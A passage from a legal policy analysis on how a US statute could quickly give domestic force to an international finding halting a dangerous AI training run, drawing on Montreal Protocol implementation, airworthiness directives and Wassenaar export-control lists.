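An amendment changes the treaty itself, for instance by adding a substance to its lists, and binds only the countries that ratify it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt one. The 1992 Copenhagen Amendment, which added controls on some CFC substitutes, needed 20 ratifications to enter into force.

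An adjustment changes the limits on a substance that the Protocol already covers. Under Article 2(9), the Protocol's secretariat must send the proposal to the parties at least six months before the meeting. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries that have longer deadlines and a majority of the other countries. The adjustment is "binding on all Parties", including those that voted against it, and no country has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies governments.

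The original voting rule favoured large users of the chemicals because the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. An amendment adopted in London in 1990 replaced that requirement with the two separate majorities, according to the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. An AI treaty that weighted votes by computing capacity would give the United States and China a similar advantage.

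Decisions cover whatever else the parties agree at their meetings. No general clause in the Protocol makes decisions binding, but some of its articles depend on them. Article 2H, for example, bans the pesticide methyl bromide except to the extent that the parties "decide to permit" production for uses they agree are critical.

### Sections 606 and 614

Under section 606 of the Clean Air Act, the head of EPA "shall promulgate regulations, after notice and opportunity for public comment", to phase out a substance faster than the Act's timetable in any of three situations. In the first two, EPA must determine that current science may make a faster schedule necessary, or that the available substitutes make one practicable. The third arises when "the Montreal Protocol is modified to include a schedule" faster than the Act's. This third situation requires no domestic finding about ozone, just as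 the drug statute requires no domestic finding about abuse when a treaty requires control.

Congress made this a dynamic reference. The U.S. Code (2015) defines the Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt and amendments that have entered into force, but the definition does not mention decisions.

Under section 614(b), if the Act's ozone provisions conflict with the Protocol, "the more stringent provision shall govern." This is nearly the reverse of the statute on WTO agreements, under which a conflicting federal statute always prevails.

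The Protocol limits each country's total production and consumption, so after the parties vote, EPA still has to propose a rule, consider comments, divide the national total among companies and tell them what records to keep. Section 606 sets no deadline for this when the parties change the schedule. Anyone can petition EPA to act, but EPA then has 180 days to answer and, if it agrees, another year to issue the regulations.

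A national limit of zero leaves no production to divide among companies, so the government could argue that section 614(b) forbids production directly, without a new rule. In 1993, EPA read the section more cautiously, as requiring the agency to adopt schedules at least as strict as the Protocol's.

### Ending CFC production by 1996

The 1990 Act gave US companies until 2000 to stop making CFCs. The parties then brought the date forward.

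| Date | Step | Days from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 1992 | President George H. W. Bush announces that US production will end by 31 December 1995 | 288 before |
| 25 November 1992 | The parties, meeting in Copenhagen, adopt the same date by adjustment | 0 |
| 18 March 1993 | EPA proposes a rule | 113 |
| 22 September 1993 | The adjustment enters into force | 301 |
| 10 December 1993 | EPA publishes the final rule | 380 |
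| 1 January 1994 | Each company's CFC allowance falls to 25% of its baseline | 402 |
| 1 January 1996 | The allowance falls to zero | 1,132 |

The rule applied to individual producers through these allowances. The federal regulation *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, in the eCFR, lists Allied-Signal, DuPont, Elf Atochem and Laroche as the companies that made CFC-12, a common refrigerant, in 1986. DuPont's baseline was 64,849 metric tons. Under the yearly percentages of baseline, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, DuPont could make about 16,200 tons in each of 1994 and 1995, and none from 1996.

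EPA could be stricter than the Montreal Protocol but not more lenient. According to EPA's final rule, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), the agency first proposed to limit CFCs in 1995 to 15% of the baseline. It settled on 25% because owners of existing equipment, including more than 100 million car air conditioners, would need the supply. It could not go higher because the Protocol set 25% as the ceiling. For methyl chloroform, a solvent, EPA allowed 30% in 1995, while the Protocol allowed 50%.

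The episode is a weak test of the treaty trigger. EPA justified the faster schedule mainly with its own findings on science and substitutes, and cited the adjustment as additional authority. The President had also chosen the date nine months before the vote, according to the *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (1992). EPA's *Accelerated Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, issued on the day of the vote, described the new date as mirroring his commitment. DuPont, which held about half the allowances, then announced that it would stop a year early because it expected demand to fall. The episode therefore does not show how EPA would have responded to a schedule that the administration or the producers opposed.

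Even with this much goodwill, EPA took 380 days after the vote to issue the rule. At that pace, a rule based on a finding made on day 40 would appear on day 420, eleven months after the training run had ended. If the agency proposed its rule on the day of the finding and then took as long as EPA did to finish it, the rule would appear on day 307.

### Methyl bromide in the D.C. Circuit

Farmers inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting to kill pests. In 1992 the parties agreed only to freeze its production, but the Clean Air Act required a phaseout within seven years, so EPA (1993) announced that production would end by 2001. In 1997 the parties adjusted the Protocol to end production in developed countries by 2005. Congress then told EPA to follow a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998", which replaced the dynamic reference with a fixed one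 for this chemical alone.

The Act lets EPA exempt critical uses, but only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". In February 2003 the United States asked the parties to allow it about 10,000 metric tons for sixteen uses in 2005. The parties deadlocked that November, but at a special meeting in March 2004 they allowed 8,942 tons. Up to 7,659 tons could be new production, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also agreed that each country with an exemption "should ensure" that it met the conditions of an earlier decision, which allowed new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken every technically and economically feasible step to reduce their need.

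EPA's rule of December 2004 allowed the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that EPA had permitted more than the parties had agreed to:

- EPA authorised all 7,659 tons of new production without subtracting the stocks that companies already held. It would not disclose their size, but the record suggested that they were at least as large as the whole US exemption for 2005.
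- It let users without a critical need draw on those stocks.
- It approved 8,942 tons without reconsidering whether users could manage with less.

EPA replied that it had kept to the parties' tonnages and that the rest of their decisions was "hortatory".

NRDC first had to show that the rule harmed its members. The D.C. Circuit initially dismissed the case because the risk seemed trivial, then changed its mind when it saw the risk calculated over a lifetime. EPA estimated that the rule gave each person a 1 in 129,000 chance of developing a non-fatal skin cancer, while the industry estimated 1 in 200,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop the cancer. A group that sued an agency for letting a dangerous training run continue might need a comparable estimate, and there is no agreed method for producing one.

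NRDC still lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). Judge Raymond Randolph held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts cannot enforce them. Both sides agreed that the decisions were not adjustments. NRDC argued that the decisions nonetheless limited EPA's powers, because the Act required EPA to respect the Protocol and the Protocol left critical uses for the parties to decide.

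Randolph thought this reading raised serious constitutional problems. If decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed the parties to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He did not rule on either point. Courts prefer to read statutes in ways that avoid constitutional doubt, and he found it "far more plausible" that the Act and the Protocol had created an ongoing political commitment.

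Randolph also reasoned that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting it, because Article 2H does not mention any conditions on exemptions. He called the article an "agreement to agree", which courts usually do not enforce even in a contract. He added that the other parties had met again after EPA's rule took effect without criticising the United States or starting the Protocol's non-compliance procedure. He compared the case to a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit, he wrote, nobody would think that they had changed US law.

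Senior Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but called the holding "precise and limited". He found it sufficient that the Protocol nowhere suggests that domestic courts must enforce these decisions, and that the decisions clarified no ambiguous term. He stressed that the court had not decided whether the United States must obey an international tribunal whose rulings it has promised to accept. The Supreme Court answered that question for ICJ judgments two years later, in *Medellín*.

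Edwards also discussed *Day v. Trans World Airlines* (1975), in which terrorists attacked passengers waiting to board a plane. The airline was liable only if the passengers were already "embarking" under an aviation treaty, and the court relied on a later agreement among airlines to interpret the treaty broadly. A US court following this approach could use an international finding to interpret a ban on "dangerous" models, much as a German court might, but a trial would be a slow way to stop a training run on day 40.

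### Objections to the ruling

Duncan Hollis, a lawyer who had advised the US delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, made the main criticism in *NRDC v. EPA*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. He objected that the court considered only two possibilities, a political commitment or a rule that US judges can enforce. A decision can also bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in its courts, as WTO rulings do. He had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the parties' decisions had no legal force. He added that the other parties' silence might simply have meant that they thought EPA had complied.

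Hollis is right about the missing category, but adding it would not have fixed the court's reasoning. John Knox, another international lawyer, pointed out in a comment on the post that the Act required EPA to stay consistent with the Protocol, so if a decision was part of what the Protocol required, the Act seemed to make that decision enforceable.

Knox also asked what the ruling meant for adjustments. The Protocol expressly makes them binding, so a court could hardly call them political commitments, and Randolph's constitutional doubts would then apply to them too. Section 606 partly addresses this concern, because an adjustment binds companies only through a regulation that EPA issues after public comment.

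Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, argues that EPA broke the Act because the Protocol permits only uses "agreed by" the parties. He persuasively distinguishes Randolph's speed limit example. The Protocol had already banned methyl bromide and left only the exceptions to later agreement, whereas Randolph's imaginary fuel treaty did not mention driving. But Cotter also relies on the phrase "binding on all Parties", which applies to adjustments, not decisions. *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, a post on the US law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, expresses the same concern as the court about giving power to a body that is not bound by US law or accountable to US voters.

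The ruling's reach depends on the difference between the tonnage and the conditions attached to it. Hollis feared that EPA could now ignore the parties' limits entirely. But if EPA had allowed 12,000 tons, the excess would arguably have violated the treaty's own text, which the Act incorporates, because Article 2H bans production except to the extent that the parties permit it. NRDC complained about the conditions, which appear only in the decisions, and did not accuse EPA of exceeding the tonnage. Randolph's holding is broad enough to cover both, but most of his reasons fit only the conditions.

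### A schedule written into the statute

Congress instead set the reductions itself for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products, in the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties brought them under the Protocol in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. The United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022, after Congress had passed the AIM Act.

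EPA applies the AIM Act's limits through annual allowances, each of which U.S. Code's *American innovation and manufacturing* (2020) defines as "a limited authorization for the production or consumption of a regulated substance". eCFR's *Phasedown schedule* sets the national limit at 60% of the baseline from 2024 to 2028 and 30% from 2029 to 2033. The AIM Act has no equivalent of section 606's treaty trigger. EPA may speed up the schedule only if someone petitions it to, so a vote by the Protocol's parties would not by itself oblige EPA to tighten the limits on US companies.

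Writing the limits into the statute avoids the constitutional problem and lets companies know their limits years ahead. Congress could do this with the fixed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The approach would not work for a finding about a particular model, since Congress cannot name a training run in a statute before anyone has planned it.

A fixed schedule also limits what a later administration can undo. According to EPA's *American Innovation and Manufacturing Act* (2025), concerns about the scope and deadlines of a 2023 rule led the agency to decide in March 2025 to reconsider it. The rule restricted HFCs in particular uses, such as commercial refrigeration. The national HFC limits were still in EPA's regulations in August 2026, and EPA could not raise them above the levels in the AIM Act unless Congress changed the law.

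### Which outputs should count

The Clean Air Act refers to adjustments and amendments to the Montreal Protocol, and NRDC lost because it relied on a decision of the parties, which was neither. The draft AI agreement would also produce several kinds of output, including pause orders and temporary changes to the FLOP thresholds. If a US statute incorporated only "the agreement and any amendments in force", a developer served with a pause order on day 40 would cite *NRDC v. EPA* and argue that the order was a later decision that Congress had never made law, with a good chance of winning.

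The statute should therefore name pause orders and threshold changes, including temporary ones, and give each legal effect from the moment the technical body issues it until the body withdraws it or it lapses. It should also expressly cover any conditions attached to them. If the technical body let a developer keep its computers running for safety tests alone, a statute that covered only the pause order might leave that restriction as unenforceable as the conditions on methyl bromide. The list should exclude guidance and technical advice, so that companies know which documents they must obey.

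Congress should also have the agency finish its rulemaking before any finding exists. EPA could tighten the CFC limits by changing a few percentages because it had already identified the producers and recorded their baselines. An AI agency could likewise take comments once, years in advance, on a regulation that ends a developer's permission to train as soon as the agency serves the developer with a pause order. The agency would then only have to serve the order on day 40.

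## Aviation: foreign airworthiness directives and ICAO standards

In November 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made a European safety order binding in the United States on the day European regulators issued it, whereas EPA took more than a year to turn the 1992 vote on CFCs into a rule. The European order barred airlines from flying certain Airbus jets until they had replaced or modified a flight-control computer. Aviation regulators routinely exchange such orders under a treaty that nearly every country has joined.

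### Standards from ICAO, directives from the designing state

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency. Under Article 37, ICAO adopts standards on subjects such as airworthiness and pilots' licences and publishes them as annexes to the convention. Two-thirds of ICAO's Council must vote to adopt a standard, which then becomes effective unless a majority of all member states object by the deadline.

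A single state can also opt out of a standard. Under Article 38, in the text published by PacLII, a legal database, a state that finds a standard impracticable must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ, which is called filing a difference. The process can take months. According to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 92 to Annex 10, Volume III* (2024), the Council amended its standards on aeronautical communications on 18 March 2024, and states had until 22 July to object and until 28 October to file differences.

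A state that opts out of ICAO's minimum standards and sets lower airworthiness requirements risks having its aircraft turned away abroad. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention obliges states to recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness only if the requirements behind them meet those standards. An AI treaty could let governments opt out of technical testing standards on similar terms but not allow them to opt out of a halt.

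Urgent faults are handled differently. Annex 8 requires the state of design, the country whose regulator approved the aircraft's design, to warn the states where such aircraft are registered. It must send them whatever it finds "necessary for the continuing airworthiness and safe operation of the aircraft" (quoted in *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)*, a 2022 ICAO paper presented by Brazil). The warning is usually an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect an aircraft, repair it or stop flying it. But the state of registry decides whether its own aircraft remain airworthy, according to ICAO (2011). Annex 8 lets it adopt the foreign information directly or assess it and take appropriate action.

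The finding therefore comes from another country's regulator, not from ICAO. A finding that AI training must stop might similarly come from a national AI safety institute under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend.

### Two ways to adopt a foreign directive

The United States makes its own assessment before giving effect to a foreign airworthiness directive. Owners of US-registered aircraft have to obey only the FAA's own directives, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, so a foreign directive has no legal effect on them until the FAA issues its own. Under Part 39 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA must first find that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It normally proposes a rule and invites comments, as it did after a European directive about cabin doors that had jammed as the evacuation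 slides deployed, according to the Federal Register. It can skip this step in an emergency. Anyone who flies an aircraft in breach of a directive violates Part 39, and each flight is a separate violation. An AI statute could similarly make each day of training a separate violation.

Under a decision of October 2003, an airworthiness directive from a non-EU state of design applies in the EU unless the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides otherwise before the directive takes effect. Australia changed its own Part 39 to similar effect in 2009, so the designing state's directive binds operators of Australian aircraft unless Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority excludes it.

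The two methods differ most when a regulator does nothing. US airlines may then keep flying, whereas in Europe and Australia the foreign directive takes effect by default. A government that wanted to protect an AI developer would have to reject the finding openly within hours under the European rule, but could leave it unanswered until day 90 under the American one.

### The A320 directive of November 2025

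On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark began to descend without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected it within seconds, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025). Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer, which helps control pitch and roll, and concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data.

Airbus alerted airlines on Friday 28 November, and EASA published its directive late that day, as the journalist Ryan Ewing reported. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) took effect at 23:59 UTC on Saturday. After that, no affected aircraft could fly until its airline had installed a safe version of the computer, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around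 6,000 A320s* (2025), while the rest of the A320 fleet kept flying.

EU regulations already forbid anyone to operate an aircraft except as an applicable directive requires, according to a standard clause in EASA (2025), so no member state had to convert the directive into national law. The Czech regulator simply posted a notice of it on its website that Friday, titled *Vydání Emergency EASA AD 2025-0268-E na letadla A319, A320 a 321* (2025).

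The FAA issued its own emergency directive the same day. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the agency ordered airlines to comply with EASA's text, with four exceptions. One exception changed the starting time to the date each operator received the FAA's directive, so the directive, as written, could ground an aircraft up to a day before EASA's deadline.

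Another exception dealt with the Airbus instructions that identify the affected aircraft. EASA accepted later approved revisions of those instructions, but the FAA specified Revision 01, dated 28 November. The FAA thus adopted a fixed text, and an American official took responsibility for it. An AI agency could do the same with a one-page order on day 40 that cites the finding by number and date. This would make it harder for a developer to argue that Congress had handed lawmaking power to foreigners. But Congress would have to require the agency to issue the order, because the FAA's powers leave it free to disagree with a foreign regulator.

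The FAA counted 2,007 aircraft of these models on the US register, of which about 550 might need work. It estimated that each would need three hours' labour costing $255, or $140,250 in total, excluding parts. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), repairing newer aircraft mostly meant undoing a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, while older ones needed new hardware. On 1 December Airbus said that fewer than 100 of the 6,000 aircraft still had to be modified.

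Both regulators invited comments after issuing their directives. The FAA published its directive in January 2026 to bind anyone who had not received it directly, and took comments until 19 February. EASA (2026) invited comments on a replacement for its emergency directive.

This is the fastest compliance in any of the cases so far, but nobody resisted. The manufacturer had itself warned of the problem, and airlines could do the work overnight, whereas the developer in the hypothetical disputes the finding.

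### The Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019

Both methods of adoption depend on the state of design issuing a directive. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, less than five months after another MAX had crashed in Indonesia and killed 189. The United States was the state of design, and on 11 March its regulator, the FAA, told other regulators that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. China grounded its MAX fleet the same day. The United Kingdom, Australia and EASA suspended MAX flights on 12 March. Canada followed on 13 March, and the FAA grounded the aircraft a few hours later, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data about the flight path.

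EASA's rule on foreign directives did not help here, because the United States had issued no grounding order to adopt. The other regulators used their own powers over aircraft on their registers or in their airspace. In 2020 a US House committee blamed the crashes partly on grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. An AI developer's home regulator could be similarly slow to act if it relied on the developer's experts. An AI treaty should therefore let other parties ask for a finding as well.

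Foreign governments would have less leverage over a training run, though, than they had over the Boeing 737 MAX. China could ground its own airlines' planes without anyone's permission. If a US company trained a model in Texas, China would have nothing on its territory to shut down. It could ban the finished model from its market, but the training would already be done.

### British Caledonian: a treaty that protected companies from a halt

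In 1979 the FAA acted sooner than foreign regulators wanted. On 25 May an engine tore loose from an American Airlines DC-10 during take-off in Chicago, and the crash killed all 271 people on board. Inspectors then found cracks in the engine mounts of other DC-10s. On 6 June the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, grounded every DC-10 on the US register by suspending the type certificate, which is the approval of the aircraft's design. Later that day, without notice or a hearing, he also banned foreign-registered DC-10s from US airspace.

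European governments also suspended their own DC-10 certificates. They then agreed on a special inspection and maintenance programme. The United Kingdom restored its certificates on 19 June, and other European states took similar action. The FAA refused to let these aircraft back into the United States until 13 July, when it lifted both the grounding and the ban. Four airlines, including British Caledonian, Lufthansa and Swissair, asked a court to set aside the ban, relying on the Chicago Convention and on aviation agreements between their governments and the United States.

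They won, in the D.C. Circuit's *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981). Judge Roger Robb, who had dissented in the marijuana case four years earlier, wrote the opinion, which held that Article 33 lets a state reject another state's certificate only if the issuing state's requirements fall below ICAO's minimum standards. The FAA had never alleged this about the Europeans. Robb acknowledged that such an accusation is diplomatically awkward, but wrote that a government must make it if it wants to rely on it.

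The government pointed to Article 9, which lets a state temporarily restrict flying over its territory in an emergency. Robb read that article as a power to close airspace to all aircraft because of conditions on the ground, not to exclude one model because of doubts about its safety. The government also argued that the foreign certificates became invalid along with the American type certificate on which they were based. Robb replied that the record did not show this dependence, and British officials had demanded additional evidence before restoring the British certificates.

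In 1981, Robb gave two reasons why Article 33 had domestic force. He held that it was self-executing, because the standards it depends on come from ICAO and not from national legislatures. He also relied on section 1102 of the Federal Aviation Act, which required the FAA to use its powers consistently with US treaty obligations. The first reason is less secure since *Medellín*. The second applies even if the treaty is not self-executing, because Congress had made compliance a condition of the FAA's power.

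The victory came long after the ban had ended. The FAA argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the D.C. Circuit heard the case because short emergency orders could recur and would otherwise escape review. A halt to AI training might well also end before any appeal. If it began on day 40 and lasted 37 days, as the DC-10 ban did, it would end on day 77.

A developer could use the same argument if an AI treaty required governments to recognise one another's training licences. Suppose a British company with a British licence trains its model in a Texas data centre, and a US official halts the run on the basis of American tests. If Congress had copied section 1102 into the AI statute, the company could argue that the official had to respect the British licence. The treaty should therefore end recognition as soon as the international body makes a finding against the run. It should also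 let the host country briefly suspend a run on its own evidence, and state plainly that this power can be used against a single model, because Robb's reading of Article 9 shows that a general emergency clause may achieve little.

The FAA's 2019 order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX again covered foreign aircraft in US territory, but most other governments had already grounded the plane, so their airlines had little reason to object.

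### A certificate for every aircraft

Article 31 of the Chicago Convention requires every aircraft in international navigation to have a certificate of airworthiness from its state of registry. A regulator can therefore stop an aircraft by suspending a permission that the operator needs, without first proving to a judge that the aircraft is dangerous. When the FAA grounded the DC-10, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, was as unwilling as the developer in the hypothetical. It called the decision "extreme and unwarranted", according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. The 138 American DC-10s still stayed on the ground for more than five weeks.

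AI training runs have no certificate comparable to aviation's, so there is no licence that a regulator could suspend. If a licensing law made every licence for a large run lapse on notice of a finding that training must stop, the developer would need a new licence to continue and would have to go to court to get the old one back.

Trust between regulators is harder to legislate. The FAA could adopt EASA's directive within hours because the two agencies have long worked under an agreement to share safety findings, and because a mechanic can check which version of a computer an aircraft has. Even so, EASA carried out its own review after the MAX crashes and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. American and Chinese officials so far only expect to exchange best practices for testing AI models, according to Bessent. A US agency that received a finding based largely on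 Chinese tests would probably want to repeat the tests before it stopped an American company, and with fifty days of training left it might not finish in time. Joint tests with American evaluators present, held before the finding, would remove most of the reason to repeat them.

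## Export-control lists agreed without a treaty

Governments coordinate export controls on sensitive technology without a treaty, unlike aviation rules. Those in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses). The arrangement is only a political commitment, so a government that ignores the lists breaks no international law. But an exporter who wilfully ships a listed item from the United States without a required licence can go to prison for up to 20 years. In *Medellín*, by contrast, the international judgment bound the United States, but Texas had no duty to obey it.

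### Consensus on the list, discretion at home

Thirty-three states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 and 42 now take part, according to Molnár's *General Debate Statement* (2026), a speech by the head of its secretariat. The members named in its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) include the United States, Russia, India and every EU country except Cyprus, but not China. They normally meet in Vienna each December to agree changes to its export-control lists.

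Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), members "will control all items" on the lists, but they carry out every measure "on the basis of national discretion". All decisions require consensus. In a footnote, France, Russia and Ukraine say they treat the dual-use list as a reference list to help them choose what to control. The document sets no deadline for enacting a change and creates no body to judge whether a member has complied.

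Each member also decides alone whether to license a particular export. If one government refuses a licence, another may still approve an essentially identical sale. If it does so within three years of the refusal, it must tell the other members within 60 days, preferably within 30. Under a similar rule, a government that decided on day 40 to let the hypothetical training run continue could wait until day 100 to report the decision, ten days after the run had ended.

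### How the list becomes criminal law

In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which items need an export licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List. The Act favours coordination with Wassenaar and similar regimes but does not require BIS to copy their lists. BIS can move quickly because the Act exempts it from the usual duty to invite comments before making a rule. The Act also exempts BIS from the ordinary statute on court review of agencies, so an AI developer halted under a law like this would have few ways to contest the order besides constitutional claims and the argument that the agency had exceeded its powers.

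The EU's list is Annex I to Regulation 2021/821. The European Commission updates it by delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can block within two months, which either can extend by two more. The updated list is "directly applicable in all Member States" (European Commission, *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)*, 2025), so no national parliament has to enact it.

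One small change to the Wassenaar list took almost a year to reach EU law. At a meeting that ended on 4 December 2025, the Wassenaar members removed underwater vision and lighting systems from the list because they no longer saw any military significance in them. The EU removed its own entries 351 days later, on 20 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that the Commission had adopted the update on 14 September, so the final stage alone took 67 days. A finding made on day 40 that had to pass through only that stage would take effect on day 107.

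The Commission added two men to its terrorism list in six days because it had a different power, which has no waiting period for objections. EU law also has an urgent procedure for delegated acts, under which they take effect at once and the Parliament or the Council can object afterwards. A regulation on AI training would need either that kind of power or the urgent procedure.

British ministers amend the UK lists by regulation, under the Export Control Act 2002 and the Export Control Order 2008. Exporting a listed item without a valid licence is punishable by up to 10 years in prison, although most cases end in a financial settlement with the tax authority, according to the National Law Review's *The UK’s New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licene* (2026).

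Israel has a faster method than any of these. Its export-control law refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated", so new items come under control immediately, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. This gives the list full force in Israeli law, although Israel is not a member of Wassenaar, has no vote on the list and would not otherwise be bound by it. South Korea, which is a member, writes changes into its own list in batches. On 1 September 2026 it adopted about 80 changes from Wassenaar and three similar regimes, according to Yulchon's *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026).

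### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

In December 2013, after reports that authoritarian governments were using Western spyware against dissidents, the members agreed to control the trade in "intrusion software". They defined it as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections to extract data or change how a program runs. The new entries covered the technology for developing such software and the systems that generate, deliver or control it, but not the software itself.

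The EU added the entries to Annex I on 31 December 2014, 392 days after the meeting. This change also bound companies in the United Kingdom, then a member state.

BIS published a proposed rule on 20 May 2015 and asked for comments, which it was not required to do. Security researchers and technology companies objected that the wording covered much of their defensive work. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often have to send its maker a working method of attack so that the maker can fix it, and the two may be in different countries. Companies also test their own networks with intrusion tools such as Metasploit. Google warned that it might need thousands of export licences because its engineers discuss software flaws across borders every day. BIS did not adopt the proposal, and in 2016 the US government decided to renegotiate the entries themselves.

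In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'", according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). BIS did not issue its own rule, which included a licence exception for most legitimate security work, until 21 October 2021. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, 3,015 days after the original 2013 agreement, long enough for a developer to complete 33 consecutive 90-day training runs.

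The first four years of the delay did some good, because the 2013 text was too broad and American resistance led to a better one. Meanwhile, European researchers had to work under the original wording until the EU adopted the correction in December 2018. The next four years are harder to defend, because the members had already met the main objection. The United States never breached a treaty, and the other members had no formal procedure for complaining.

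An order to halt a whole class of AI training runs could be too broad in the same way and stop safety research along with dangerous work. Fifty days would not be enough to renegotiate the order. The statute would have to contain exemptions for safety research before any finding, and safety researchers should see the draft.

### When one member blocks the list

Consensus gives every member a veto. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block updates to the list, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Outsiders cannot easily check this because members keep their discussions confidential, but the European Commission (2025) also attributed the small number of changes to "the behaviour of Russia". In 2025 the members still made routine revisions to the entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes. The deadlock seems mainly to affect new technologies such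 as quantum computers.

Governments that wanted those controls began adopting them outside the arrangement. Hogan Lovells names seven EU countries with national lists, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, and notes that the lists may differ in wording and coverage. The United Kingdom added its own entries in April 2024.

On 6 September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed worldwide licence requirements on several quantum, semiconductor and 3D-printing items, most of them effective the same day. It also created a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. BIS lists these countries in a separate chart, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing*. ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum* reports that the first eligible countries were close allies in Western Europe, Australia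 and Japan. A government that copies the US controls thus gains easier trade with the United States, without a treaty requiring the controls.

The European Commission may add an item to Annex I only if member states have committed themselves to control it under an international regime or a treaty. To get around this limit, a 2024 Commission white paper suggested listing items that one member of a regime had blocked but others supported, according to Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*. On 23 May 2025 the EU's member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission then created a separate series of EU-only entries, which took effect on 15 November, 176 days later. An exporter could object that Wassenaar never adopted these commitments and that Cyprus does not belong to it. But the regulation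 refers to commitments that the member states have accepted, and the Commission can argue that a state may accept one without Russia's agreement.

The EU added a second group of items in November 2026, mostly chips for data centres and chipmaking equipment. The EU's sanctions regulation bans exports to Russia of everything in Annex I, so the ban covers each new entry from the day it takes effect. Russia's veto has therefore not kept these items available to Russian buyers.

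Congress could guard against the same deadlock in a statute on AI training by naming two triggers, either of which would be enough: a formal finding by the international body, or matching findings by the testing agencies of several named partner countries. With the second trigger, one government's veto would not prevent the others from halting runs on their own territory, but a run in the country that cast the veto could continue.

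### AI models on the lists

The United States has already listed AI models once. In January 2025 BIS began to control the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a closed model is one whose developer has not published them. The threshold was a hundred times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The control applied only to exporting the weights, so a company could still train a model of any size if it kept the weights in the country.

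Compliance with the rule was due to begin on 15 May 2025, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Two days earlier, BIS told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The listing stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Before the removal, the law firm Pillsbury reported GAO's view that a blanket decision not to enforce a rule can count as a rule that the agency must submit to Congress. Submission gives Congress a chance to object, but it would not stop a training run if an agency declined to enforce a halt. The statute should let a court order the agency to act, and should specify who can ask for such an order.

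No international listing has replaced the American one. The Wassenaar chair's account of the 2025 changes mentions no AI models, and National Law Review's account of the EU's latest update mentions no model weights. The next Wassenaar meeting is due in December 2026. China, which is not a Wassenaar member, proposed in October to prohibit exports of 23 AI technologies or require licenses for them. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibition would cover large models that are trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and provided as services.

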